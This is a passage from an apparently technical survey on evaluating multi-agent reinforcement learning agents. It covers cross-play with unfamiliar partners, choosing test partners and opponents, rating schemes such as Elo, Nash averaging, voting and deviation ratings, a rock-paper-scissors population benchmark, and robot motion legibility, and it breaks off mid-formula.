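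Leibo and colleagues trained three algorithms, each in an ordinary version and a prosocial version that shared rewards among the players. In Stag Hunt, cooperation gives the highest reward but is risky if the other player doesn't cooperate. The prosocial versions of two algorithms scored about as well as the ordinary versions in training but scored closer to random play in the test scenarios. They had learned only to cooperate, so uncooperative bots could exploit them. In Clean Up, by contrast, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. In one game about chemical reactions, agents did well in training and in tests with bots but poorly in tests alongside copies of themselves, because each had specialised in part of the work.

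*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. *RPM* (2022) used it as intended, to compare how well different training methods prepare agents for unfamiliar players. *CoDreamer* (2024) used only the substrates, without the test scenarios, because it studied cooperation within a trained team, so its results don't show how its agents would do with unfamiliar players.

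*Melting Pot Contest*, by Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, describes a 2023 competition that used the suite to test cooperation with new partners. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares the tested agents' returns with the bots', and the comparison supports using measures besides the agents' average return. An agent can raise its own return at the bots' expense, which the main score would count as an improvement. Leibo and colleagues had already suggested reporting the bots' return as a secondary measure.

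A later contest applied a similar idea to language-model agents in negotiations and other situations where interests only partly align. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports that the agents fell well short of cooperating reliably across partners and settings.

### Why separately trained partners fail together

Two cooperative agents can fail when paired, even if the same algorithm trained both. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a signalling game. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob guesses the number, and the pair gains a point if he is right and loses one if he is wrong. Either player can also end the round for no points.

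One pair may learn to use A, B, C and D for 1, 2, 3 and 4. Another may learn the same code with B and C swapped. Each pair scores a perfect 16. But if Alice from the first pair plays with Bob from the second, and neither adapts, they get 1 and 4 right and 2 and 3 wrong, for an average score of zero. If all 24 possible codes were equally likely, two separately trained players would agree on one number in four on average. Their expected score would be −8, so they would do better to end every round without guessing.

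Cross-play measures this kind of failure. Take two independent training runs of the same algorithm. The first run produces a player for each seat, a₁ and a₂, and the second run produces b₁ and b₂. Swapping partners between the runs gives

$$\text{cross-play} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[J(a_1,b_2) + J(b_1,a_2)\big]$$

where J is the team's expected return and 𝔼 is the average over pairs of runs. Each player has learned to act in the situations that its own partner creates. A new partner leads it into situations it rarely or never met in training, where its actions may be poor. The measure requires no extra training, and ten runs already provide 90 new pairings.

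A high cross-play score doesn't guarantee that an agent can work with other kinds of partner. In the earlier driving example, runs that all learned to keep left would have perfect cross-play scores but would still fail with people who keep right. A method that makes separate runs behave alike, as QED does for single robots, could therefore raise cross-play scores without making agents better at working with other kinds of partner.

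A harder test pairs agents trained with different algorithms, but even then the test partners may have been made in the same way as the training partners. Ni and colleagues tested their agents with ten new partners on seven layouts of Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. Their method matched or beat the standard approach on six of the layouts when the players could see the whole kitchen. But the training partners and the test partners had both been trained with randomly altered rewards, so the result is good evidence that the method works with new partners of that kind, but weaker evidence that it would work with partners made in another way.

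### Choosing partners by the reply they need

Suppose an evaluator has three test partners for Overcooked. The first brings onions to the pot along the left side of the kitchen, the second along the right side, and the third serves the finished soup. An agent can work well with both onion carriers by serving soup, but with the third partner it has to bring the onions itself. Testing the agent with only the two onion carriers would therefore test one skill, even though the partners take different routes.

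Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, therefore choose test partners for the diversity of their best responses, the policies that earn the most with each partner. The selection has six steps:

1. List the important events in the game, such as picking up an onion. Give a few of them random bonuses or penalties, and add these to the normal reward.
2. Train a partner on this altered reward alongside a teammate that receives only the normal reward. The teammate becomes an approximate best response. Repeat with other bonuses and penalties to produce many candidates.
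3. Describe each best response by how often each event occurs when it plays.
4. Compute the similarity of every two best responses as the dot product of their descriptions, and search for the set of partners whose similarity matrix has the largest determinant.
5. Add earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners, with which the best response earns about half as much.
6. Train best responses to the final set, to use as a standard for scoring.

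In the kitchen example, let each description contain two numbers, one for bringing onions and one for serving soup. The best response to either onion carrier is (0, 1), and the best response to the server is (1, 0). The similarity matrices for the two onion carriers and for one carrier with the server are

$$K_{\text{carriers}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_{\text{carrier, server}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

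The first determinant is 0 and the second is 1, so the method picks one carrier and the server. Describing the partners themselves would not lead to this choice. If left-hand trips, right-hand trips and servings counted as separate events, any two of the three partners would have a determinant of 1.

The determinant also depends on how many events the players trigger. Doubling every event count for one best response quadruples it, unless the evaluator first scales the descriptions to the same length. The designer also has to list the right events, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no list is likely to cover everything real partners do.

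Their score, best-response proximity, divides the agent's return with a partner p by the return of the best response to that partner:

$$\text{proximity}(\pi,p) = \frac{J(\pi,p)}{J(\text{BR}(p),p)}$$

The division matters when some partners are much more capable than others. In this invented example, two agents each play with an expert and a beginner:

| | With the expert | With the beginner | Mean return | Mean proximity |
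|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 200 | 40 | 120 | 1.00 |
| Agent A | 160 | 8 | 84 | 0.50 |
| Agent B | 120 | 40 | 80 | 0.80 |

Agent A has the higher mean return because the expert makes large returns possible. Agent B achieves the highest possible return with the beginner and has the higher proximity. Neither ranking is right for every purpose, but A is the better choice if the agent will work only with experts.

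To check their test partners, Wang and colleagues had people play Overcooked with agents from five training methods, then compared how the methods ranked with people and with three kinds of artificial partner. On a layout called Counter Circuit, the ranking with ZSC-Eval partners was the same as with people, a rank correlation of 1.00. The correlation was 0.60 for partners trained to imitate people and only 0.10 for self-play partners. One method, COLE, ranked first with self-play partners but fourth with people. On a second layout, Coordination Ring, the correlation was 0.90 for both ZSC-Eval and imitation partners and 0.70 for self-play partners.

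These correlations cover only five methods on two layouts. All the tests ranked agents trained by plain self-play last, which alone would give an average correlation of 0.5 if the other four methods were ranked at random. The evidence for ZSC-Eval is encouraging, but it comes mainly from one layout.

Good partners also can't make up for a game that requires little coordination. On two common Overcooked layouts, even plain self-play agents did well, and all the methods scored similarly. Adding recipes to other layouts made the differences larger.

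### Checking the test partners themselves

*JaxAHT*, a software library from September 2026, supplies test teammates for the card game Hanabi, Overcooked and a food-gathering game. Some teammates follow hand-written rules, some were trained by reinforcement learning, and some are based on human play. The library's developers checked the teammates' diversity in two ways.

The developers first checked the teammates with a cross-play matrix. They trained a best response to each teammate and paired every best response with every teammate. If each teammate needs a different response, returns should be high on the diagonal, where each best response plays with its own teammate, and low elsewhere. Returns were generally higher on the diagonal, but some groups of teammates also did well with each other's best responses. This was most common among teammates of the same type, such as those trained with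 PPO. Such similar teammates add less to the test than the same number of distinct ones would.

Returns off the diagonal can also be low because a best response is so fragile that it fails with any new teammate, even one that behaves almost like its own. For the second check, the developers therefore trained a network to identify which pair of players had produced a trajectory, then plotted the network's internal representation of each trajectory. On an Overcooked layout, the pairs occupied largely separate areas of the plot. This is limited evidence of diversity, because the network was trained to tell the pairs apart and could have used any consistent difference, including small habits that wouldn't affect a partner.

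The study also found that agents trained with many partners sometimes earned more with a test teammate than the best response trained for that teammate alone. A weak best response makes a cooperative agent look better than it is, just as a weak exploiter does for a competitive one. If the true best return is 100 but the evaluator's best response earns 80, an agent that earns 60 has a proximity of 0.75 instead of 0.60. The developers reduced this error by using the highest return that any agent had achieved with each teammate.

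With these teammates, no training method was best on every task. COLE was often the weakest but did best with teammates trained by IPPO, a standard method in which each player learns separately with PPO. This fits the earlier result that COLE looked strong with self-play partners and weak with people.

The test set may still favour some methods. CoMeDi, one of the three strongest, also produced some of the test teammates. FCP, another of the three, trains its agents with IPPO partners, and IPPO produced other test teammates. This overlap can't fully explain the ranking, because the third, ROTATE, produced no test teammates, while BRDiv and LBRDiv produced some but were not among the strongest. Reporting results separately for each type of teammate, as the developers also did, makes any such advantage easier to see.

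### Picking opponents by tournament

The same question arises when an algorithm chooses opponents to train against. Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, evolved players for both sides of three simple games, including one in which a fast cat chases an agile mouse. Each side in turn evolved against a fixed set of opponents chosen from the other side's latest players. The study compared four ways of choosing them:

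- Behaviour picks opponents whose games look different to an image-recognition model.
- Random picks them by chance.
- Ranking first plays every candidate against the other side's current set. A candidate cat, for example, will find some mice easier to catch than others. The method groups cats that find the same mice easy or hard, and keeps the best cat from each group.
- Pareto uses the same games but favours candidates that no other candidate outperforms across all the opponents.

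At the end, the final players from all four methods met in one large tournament. The results for the cat-and-mouse game were as follows:

| | Ranking | Pareto | Behaviour | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best cat's win rate | 56.7% | 52.6% | 42.0% | 39.5% |
| Best mouse's win rate | 87.4% | 87.7% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Cats' expertise | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Cats' coverage | 58% | 56% | 48% | 55% |

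To calculate expertise, Anne and colleagues found the best result that any cat in the set achieved against each mouse, then took the lowest of those results. A value above 0.5 means that the set contains a winning cat for every mouse. Only the two tournament methods achieved this. Coverage is the share of the different kinds of challenge that the set presents.

Choosing opponents that looked different was little better than choosing at random, while choosing them by their results produced clearly stronger cats but barely changed the mice. Coverage didn't improve consistently either. In the paddle game Pong, Ranking's left-hand players covered 40% of the challenges, compared with 54% for Behaviour. The study's claim that tournaments increase diversity therefore depends on how diversity is measured. The tournaments also require many extra games, and the algorithm doesn't reuse most of their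 results.

None of the methods removed all weaknesses. In all three games, even the most robust players typically lost to at least one opponent in the final tournament. That tournament included only players from four versions of the same algorithm, so outside opponents might have exposed more weaknesses.

### Switching opponents during the test

Some agents adapt as they play, and a test with one fixed opponent can't show whether they notice when the opponent changes. In *From Player to Master*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that plays games with the help of a second model, which updates written notes after each game. The agent played five games against opponent A and then five against opponent B, keeping its notes throughout, and only the games against B counted.

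The test used rock-paper-scissors and a form of poker. The rock-paper-scissors score is rounds won minus rounds lost in a six-round game. The poker score is the number of chips won over two games played with the same cards but with the seats swapped.

| Before the five scored games against B | Rock-paper-scissors | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier games, and no notes at any point | 0.43 | −1.36 |
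| No earlier games | 3.28 | 2.03 |
| Five games against A | 2.56 | 3.26 |
| Five games against B | 5.22 | 3.58 |

After the switch from opponent A to opponent B, the agent still did far better with notes than without them. But in rock-paper-scissors it did worse than an agent that had started fresh against B, so its notes on A were partly a handicap. In poker, the games against A helped, possibly because the agent had learned something useful against both opponents. The comparison with a fresh start is essential because otherwise the switch would appear harmless in both games.

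In a separate poker test, the agent scored lower the more often its opponent changed: 2.03 against a single opponent, 1.76 when the opponent changed every five games and 1.21 when it changed every two. It scored 1.25 against an opponent that kept its own notes.

An average over five games also doesn't show how quickly the agent recovers. *Epistemic Social Learning* (2026) uses matches of 1,000 rounds and scores the 100 rounds after each switch by how much less the agent earned than a player who already knew the new opponent's behaviour. The opponent switches every 200 rounds and also at random moments, so an agent can't succeed just by learning the schedule. *SafeAdapt-Poker* tests the agent against each held-out opponent for 16 hands without a switch and another 16 with a switch at hand 8, which helps separate the effect of the switch from the difficulty of the opponent. However, its training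 and held-out opponents draw on the same list of playing styles.

### What each kind of test player misses

Scripted opponents are easy to reproduce, but they do only what their designers thought of. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues used the built-in players of a football simulator, which all follow the same rules. These players had no natural division into training and test opponents, so the football results cover only familiar opponents. Cai and colleagues had experienced players write strategies and used a language model to expand the set. But a single language model played all of these strategies, so any weakness in how it follows instructions would affect every opponent.

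Learned players can behave in ways that no designer planned, but they tend to share habits that come from their training method. The correlation of 0.60 on Counter Circuit suggests that training players to imitate people doesn't fully solve this.

Human players are the most realistic test for an agent that will work with people, but they are expensive, and nobody can repeat a test exactly because people learn and change. For the food-gathering game alone, the JaxAHT team collected 1,299 games from 180 people, whom they paid $8 to $9 an hour. They used the recordings to train a human-like teammate that other researchers can test against repeatedly, though this teammate can represent only the people and situations in the recordings.

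Another problem with publishing the test players is that researchers can then train against them. Agapiou and colleagues allow any training method that doesn't train on the test scenarios, but this rule depends on trust. Researchers can overfit without breaking it by trying many versions of an agent and reporting the one with the best test score. The JaxAHT study guarded against this by choosing each method's settings using a separate group of teammates that appeared in neither training nor the final test.

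Another precaution is to make the test players available only through an evaluation service. A separate Hanabi benchmark does this with human-like players trained on about 100,000 human games. This makes it harder to train against them, but also harder for outsiders to check how varied they are. For competitive agents, even a secret set of opponents would go out of date, as the old adversaries did for KataGo.

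## How should results against many opponents be summarised?

Once every agent has played every other, the results form a table with a row and a column for each agent. Forty agents make 780 pairings, so most readers want a single score for each agent. To reduce a row to one number, the evaluator has to decide how much each opponent counts.

A plain average counts every opponent equally. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and three players always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively. Each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so all three average 0. If a second rock player enters, paper beats two of its three opponents and rises to +1/3, while scissors loses to two of its three and falls to −1/3, even though neither has changed how it plays. The same thing happens when a developer enters several versions of one agent.

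### What an Elo rating assumes

The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player i a rating rᵢ and predicts the probability that i beats j:

$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}$$

In the Elo system, players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was a surprise. The ratings settle when every player's predicted number of wins matches the actual number. Elo works even when most players have never met each other, which is one reason it is popular.

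But, as the attacks on KataGo showed, a single rating per player can't represent a cycle. In the three-player example, rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating, so Elo predicts a 50% chance in matches whose outcome is certain. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes a real cycle among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version 70% of the time, the second always beat a program called Zen, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. An extended Elo that gives each player extra numbers to describe cycles predicted all three favourites correctly, but copied players can still distort it.

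Elo can also mispredict results when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which agent A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. The first result alone would put A about 35 points above B, and the second would put B about 14 points above C. Elo assumes these gaps add up, so A would be 49 points above C and have only a 57% chance of beating it. With one copy of each agent, the direct results between A and C raise the prediction to about 78%. With ten copies of B, the matches against B outweigh the direct results, and the prediction falls to 63%.

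A high rating also does not rule out a serious weakness. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a study of competitive Pokémon, took the agent with the highest Elo rating in each of four settings and trained an exploiter against it. All four exploiters won nearly every game.

### Averaging against an unbeatable mix

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to remove the effect of copies. Imagine two team captains who each send one agent to play, and who may choose it at random. A captain who always sends rock will lose to one who sends paper, but nobody can beat a captain who sends rock, paper and scissors equally often. An agent's Nash average is its average result against an unbeatable mix of this kind:

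$$n_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,p^*_j$$

Here Aᵢⱼ is agent i's result against agent j, and p\*ⱼ is agent j's share of the mix. When several mixes are unbeatable, the method uses the most even one, measured by entropy. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that this mix is always unique.

With two rock players, a mix is unbeatable if rock, paper and scissors each make up a third of it, however the two rock players split their third. The most even mix gives each rock player a sixth. Paper beats the rock third of the mix and loses to the scissors third, so its Nash average is 0.

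| Player | Plain average | Share of the mix | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Second rock | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Paper | +1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Scissors | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The method removes the distortion, but a small change in one result can greatly change the ratings. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C is very slightly ahead of A, the three form a cycle and all get a Nash average of 0. If A is very slightly ahead, A beats both of the others and makes up the whole mix. B's rating then drops to −1.5 on the log-odds scale that Balduzzi and colleagues use, while C's stays close to 0. A tiny change in the results between A and C has therefore put B well below C, even though B beats C 82% of the time.

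Nash averaging can also compare agents across tasks by treating each task as an opponent. The mix then concentrates on the tasks that are hardest for the best agents. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues applied it to eight agents on 54 Atari games. Four agents tied for first place, and only four games had any weight. When they added a human player and a random one, four games again had weight, but only one was the same as before. They had to rescale the scores first, because one game's large negative scores would otherwise have given it all the weight.

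A Nash mix can also serve as a fixed test opponent. *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds one from ten saved policies and measures win rates against it, because Elo ratings depend heavily on which policies are in the pool. The mix still depends on which ten policies the researchers saved.

### Treating each result as a vote

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues suggest treating each task or game as a voter that ranks the agents. The evaluator then needs no common scale for the scores, but has to choose a voting method. Suppose three agents finish five events in these orders:

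- C, A, B (in two events)
- A, C, B
- A, B, C
- B, C, A

A and C tie on first places, with two each. They also tie under the Borda method, which here gives two points for first place and one for second. Elo rates them equally too, because A makes up for losing to C by beating B more often than C does. But C finishes ahead of A in three of the five events and ahead of B in three. If each event counts as a vote, this makes C a Condorcet winner, an agent that beats each of the others in a majority of votes. Some voting methods always put such an agent first.

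Of the nine methods in the study, only ranked pairs, Schulze and maximal lotteries guarantee that adding copies of an agent doesn't change the result. Like Nash averaging, maximal lotteries finds an unbeatable mix of agents, but it does so from a table of vote margins. The mix contains only agents, so every task keeps its vote. The evaluator can give a task more weight by counting its vote twice, which Nash averaging over tasks is designed to prevent.

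Every voting method ranked GPT-4 first among 25 language models tested on eight tasks. But Nash averaging put 86.5% of the weight on the only task where GPT-4 was not first, and GPT-4 then tied with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues also tested whether voting methods could predict results in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. They ranked players using about 28,000 online games and compared the ranking with the final order in 3,000 others, repeating this with 50 random splits. Accuracy depended on the voting method. Copeland's method, which counts majority wins over other players, made the fewest errors and was significantly better than Elo, while Borda was significantly worse than Elo.

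The main drawback of voting is that it ignores the size of a win, so an agent that comes second by one point gets the same vote as one that comes second by a thousand.

### Deviation ratings

Nash averaging was designed for two players with opposed interests. Other games may have several equilibria that give different ratings, and a copied strategy can change which one the method selects. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) shows this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers approach each other and each swerves or goes straight. In the most even equilibrium, each driver swerves 11 times out of 12. But if "go straight" is listed twice, the most even equilibrium has one driver always going straight and the other always swerving.

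Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid having to choose an equilibrium. Imagine a referee who draws a combination of strategies, one for each player, from a probability distribution σ. For each strategy, the method calculates how much a player would gain on average by ignoring the referee and always using that strategy:

$$\text{gain}_p(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\big[G_p(s,\,a_{-p})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\big[G_p(a)\big]$$

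Here s is the strategy that player p always uses, a is the combination that the referee draws, a₋ₚ is the other players' part of it, and Gₚ is player p's payoff. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over the referee's draws. The ratings come from a repeated calculation:

1. Find the distribution that makes the largest gain as small as possible.
2. Give that gain as a rating to the strategies that can't go any lower, and hold it fixed.
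3. Repeat with the remaining strategies until each has a rating.

No rating is above zero, and the best strategies are rated closest to zero. Adding a copy of a strategy doesn't change the ratings, because it only repeats a constraint already in the calculation. For two players with opposed interests, the ratings equal the Nash averages up to a constant, so the two rock players, paper and scissors still tie.

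The calculation can be large, because the distribution covers every combination of strategies. Three players with 100 strategies each have a million combinations, and the roughly 53,000 people in the Diplomacy data would make about 10³³ possible tables of seven.

Deviation ratings also tend to produce ties at the top. On LiveBench, which tests language models on 18 tasks, four of the models available in August 2024 shared first place, each with different strengths. Marris and colleagues consider this sensible when no model is best at everything, but a tie doesn't help someone who has to choose one model.

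They also tested whether the ratings could guide training. Starting with eight random policies per player, they repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. Both plain averages and deviation ratings moved the policies closer to equilibrium in a game with opposed interests, but only deviation ratings did so in a game where interests partly aligned. But the policies' average payoffs fell by similar amounts under both methods, so deviation ratings did better only on a measure closely related to the ratings themselves.

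### Forty-three programs playing rock-paper-scissors

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) reports an agent's average result and its worst result separately before combining them. The opponents are 43 programs from two competitions in the early 2000s. A match lasts 1,000 rounds, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, and each program has access to all earlier rounds.

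Some of the programs are deliberately weak. One always plays rock, and another always plays whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move. Iocaine Powder, which won the first competition, makes several predictions of the opponent's next move. For each prediction it works out the direct reply, the move that beats the counter to that reply, and so on. It then uses whichever strategy would have done best so far. Greenberg, the winner of the second competition, adds more predictors to the same design.

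The benchmark gives every agent three scores:

- Population return is its average result per match against a program picked at random from the 43.
- Within-population exploitability is the most that any of the 43 programs wins from it on average.
- The aggregate score is the first minus the second.

The second score covers only the agent's hardest opponent. The conditional value at risk over opponents, for example the average result against the hardest five, would be less sensitive to one unusual program.

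| Player | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.15 | 3.65 | 284.50 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.00 | 5.00 | 250.00 |
| PopRL | 258.00 | 10.98 | 247.02 |
| Language model (Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters) | 201.00 | 45.80 | 155.20 |
| ContRM | 164.77 | 16.27 | 148.51 |
| Q-learning, recall of 10 rounds | −0.52 | 8.62 | −9.14 (printed as 8.10) |

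PopRL, the best learning agent, trained against a copy of itself and the same 43 programs used to test it, so its score doesn't show how it would do against unfamiliar opponents. A related experiment suggests that its score against them could be much lower. IMPALA, the reinforcement learning method behind PopRL, earned about 220 points per match after training against all 43 programs. When it trained against 33 of them and played the other ten, it earned 120 to 130.

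The language model and ContRM had no such training. The language model predicted the opponent's next move from the moves so far, and the researchers' code played the move that beats the predicted one. The model's size greatly affected its results, since a version with 400 million parameters had an aggregate score of −212.9. ContRM learned during the match which simple rules, such as copying the opponent's last move, would have worked best.

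The Q-learning score in the last row is wrong. Subtracting 8.62 from −0.52 gives −9.14, but the paper prints 8.10, which is their sum. The paper also describes 8.1 as the best score among its basic learning agents. After the correction, the best score in that table is 1.55, for a version of deep Q-learning that chooses its moves more randomly.

The corrected score is almost the same as the random player's −9.31. An agent that remembers ten rounds can face about 3.5 billion histories, so it probably saw most of them too rarely to learn anything. Even the exploitability of 8.62 may be mostly due to chance. A random player breaks even on average, but its result in a single match typically varies by about 26 points. If each of the 43 averages covered 50 matches, the worst would be about 8 points below zero by luck alone.

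### How predictable the programs are

A program can win at rock-paper-scissors only by predicting its opponent. To measure how predictable the programs were, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues trained a separate neural network to guess each one's next move. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The networks' accuracy ranged from 48% to 94% on the programs that people had entered in the competition.

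They also trained one network on 30 of the programs without giving it each program's identity. It predicted those programs' moves with 69.1% accuracy in games among themselves, and the other 13 programs' moves with 55.7%. The programs therefore share habits that an agent can learn from some of them and use against others. This makes the benchmark a reasonable test of generalisation, but success on it might depend on habits that are common among these programs and rare elsewhere.

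Predictability also affects the exploitability score, because the 43 programs don't expose every weakness. As a check, the researchers trained eight exploiters against each program and kept the best result. The exploiters won an average of 420.3 points per match, compared with 316.1 for the most successful of the 43 programs. The 43 programs therefore revealed 75.2% of the exploitability that the trained exploiters revealed, though for most individual programs the figure was between 50% and 100%.

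One of the programs plays a fixed sequence based on the digits of pi. The most any of the 43 programs wins from it is 81 points, but an opponent that knew the sequence would win all 1,000 rounds. The within-population score takes much less computation than training exploiters, but it can make a very weak program look fairly safe.

### Later results on the benchmark

In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write programs to play the game. In each of 20 rounds, the model received the current opponents' code or a description of them and wrote a program to beat them. That program then joined the pool. The best version of the method averaged an aggregate score of 122.1. The most successful run had a population return of 238.3, between those of the second- and third-best competition programs. Gemma 3, a smaller language model that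 predicted moves directly, scored 126.0.

None of these scores is close to Greenberg's 284.50. But both language models date from 2025, so the results don't show what newer ones could do. The written programs have a practical advantage because, once written, they don't need the language model, which has to run 1,000 times per match when it plays directly.

The version with the most powerful search for new programs had the lowest exploitability of those tested, 25.2, but a population return of only 50.5. Hennes and colleagues explain that training towards an equilibrium gives weak opponents little weight, so the method gains little by learning to beat them. The uniform player from the earlier example is the extreme case, since it gains nothing even from weak opponents. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), a language model prompted to choose its moves at random averaged about zero against ten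 strong programs from a different collection.

### Do all opponents deserve the same weight?

The aggregate score gives return and exploitability equal weight, which Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues present as a simple assumption that others can change. Greenberg has the highest return and is less exploitable than every other program except the random one, so it stays first unless exploitability counts more than 100 times as much as return. The order below first place is more sensitive to the weights. For example, PopRL overtakes Iocaine Powder if exploitability counts less than half as much as return.

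Giving all 43 opponents equal weight has a larger effect. The 70-billion-parameter language model won between 846 and 1,000 points per match against six very predictable programs, and those six matches supply about two-thirds of its population return. Adding three more programs like them would raise its score considerably, even if it played no better.

Marris and colleagues argue that the weights should reflect which strategies opponents would sensibly use. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, rock gains 4 points against scissors, paper gains 2 against rock, and scissors gains 1 against paper. Both players lose 8 if they choose the same move. A plain average ranks rock first, largely because of its win over scissors. But opponents who notice how badly scissors does will play it less, so rock's win over it should count for less. Their deviation ratings rate all three moves equally.

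This argument assumes that opponents adapt, and the 43 programs show what happens to the ratings when they don't. A perfectly random player breaks even against every opponent, so its Nash average is 0. No player can have a Nash average above 0, because by definition no player beats the mix. The random player would therefore tie for first place with the best other programs, even though Greenberg earns 288 points more per match than the random player against the actual population.

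*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) makes a related objection. In one of its tournaments, where programs could read each other's strategies, it was an equilibrium for everyone to use a program that never cooperated. Another program did at least as well against every entrant and better against some, but this advantage did not count because the equilibrium gave those entrants no weight. The paper solves this by using equilibria that give every opponent at least a little weight. However, Balduzzi and colleagues point out that adding copies of an agent can change a smoothed equilibrium of this kind. An evaluator who wants every opponent to count may therefore have to remove duplicates by hand.

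If the evaluator knows which opponents the agent will meet, the simplest choice is to weight them by how often they will appear. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested agents this way in a version of Diplomacy without messages between players. Each of the tournament's 200 games had one agent and six people. DORA, an agent that had learned only from self-play and does very well among copies of itself, averaged 13% of the available score, slightly below an equal share of 14%. Two agents trained to stay closer to human play averaged 26% and 27%. With 50 games per agent, the standard errors were 3 to 4 percentage points, so these two agents clearly did better than DORA, but the difference between them could be due to chance.

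## Can people tell what an agent is trying to do?

An agent can beat every opponent in a test and still be hard for a person to understand. Suppose a nurse watches a hospital robot set off down a corridor with a box of medicine. She might want to predict its next action (it will keep going straight), infer its goal (it is heading for the children's ward) or describe its plan (it will deliver the medicine and then recharge). She may be able to do one of these without being able to do the others. If the corridor leads to every ward, for example, she can predict the robot's next ten steps without knowing where it is going.

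*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) proposes separate tests of whether people can predict an agent's next action, its goal and its sub-goals. Predictions of the next action are easy to score because the policy supplies the correct answer, but one action out of hundreds explains little about an episode. Predicting the goal covers the whole episode, but researchers have to train a separate agent for each candidate goal. Sub-goals, such as crossing a bridge to protect a villager, come closest to a plan, but researchers have no agreed way to determine an agent's true sub-goal and may have to label them by hand.

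An explanation can help people recognise how an agent will behave but barely improve their predictions of whether it will succeed. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022), people watched ten trajectories of an agent in a grid world and then tried to recognise how the same agent would behave from a new starting position. They were right 4% of the time after watching randomly chosen trajectories, 15% after watching trajectories around critical states, and 36% after watching counterfactual trajectories, which show the agent in more unusual situations. When asked whether the agent would succeed from a new position, people were right 63%, 64% and 69% of the time, respectively. The groups were small, with 10 people each for the first question and about 20 for the second.

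### Legibility and predictability

Robotics has the most precise definition of how easily an observer can infer a goal. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, call a movement legible if it lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. They call it predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. They compare predictable movement to the usual handwriting people use in a diary, and legible movement to the more careful handwriting they use in a note for someone else.

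In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) found in experiments that making a robot's motion predictable can conflict with making it legible, meaning that observers can quickly infer its goal. Suppose two bottles stand close together and a robot arm reaches for the one on the right. A straight reach is predictable, but for most of the way it could be aimed at either bottle. An arc that swings out to the right is less expected, but it soon rules out the left-hand bottle.

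The definition treats the observer as someone who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. For a goal G and an observed movement m,

$$P(G\mid m)=\frac{P(m\mid G)\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'}P(m\mid G')\,P(G')}$$

Suppose goals A and B are equally likely at first, and the robot takes a step it would take with probability 0.9 if its goal were A and 0.3 if its goal were B. The observer's belief in A becomes 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. A second step of the same kind raises it to 0.675/(0.675 + 0.075) = 0.9. A step that is equally likely under both goals does not change the belief, even if it was easy to predict.

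The legibility of a whole trajectory ξ is the average belief in the true goal G\*, with a weight f(t) that is larger for earlier moments:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi)=\frac{\int P(G^*\mid \xi_{0\to t})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int f(t)\,dt}$$

For example, suppose a robot takes four steps, weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1 in order. Two are informative, like those above, and two fit both goals equally well. If the informative steps come first, the observer's beliefs are 0.75, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and the score is 0.84. If they come last, the beliefs are 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and the score is 0.59. The observer ends up equally sure in both cases, but has less time to react in the second.

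To obtain the step probabilities, Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect efficient movement. A path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises, where the cost might be its length. If V_G(x) is the lowest cost of reaching G from x, then after the robot moves from S to Q the belief in G is approximately proportional to

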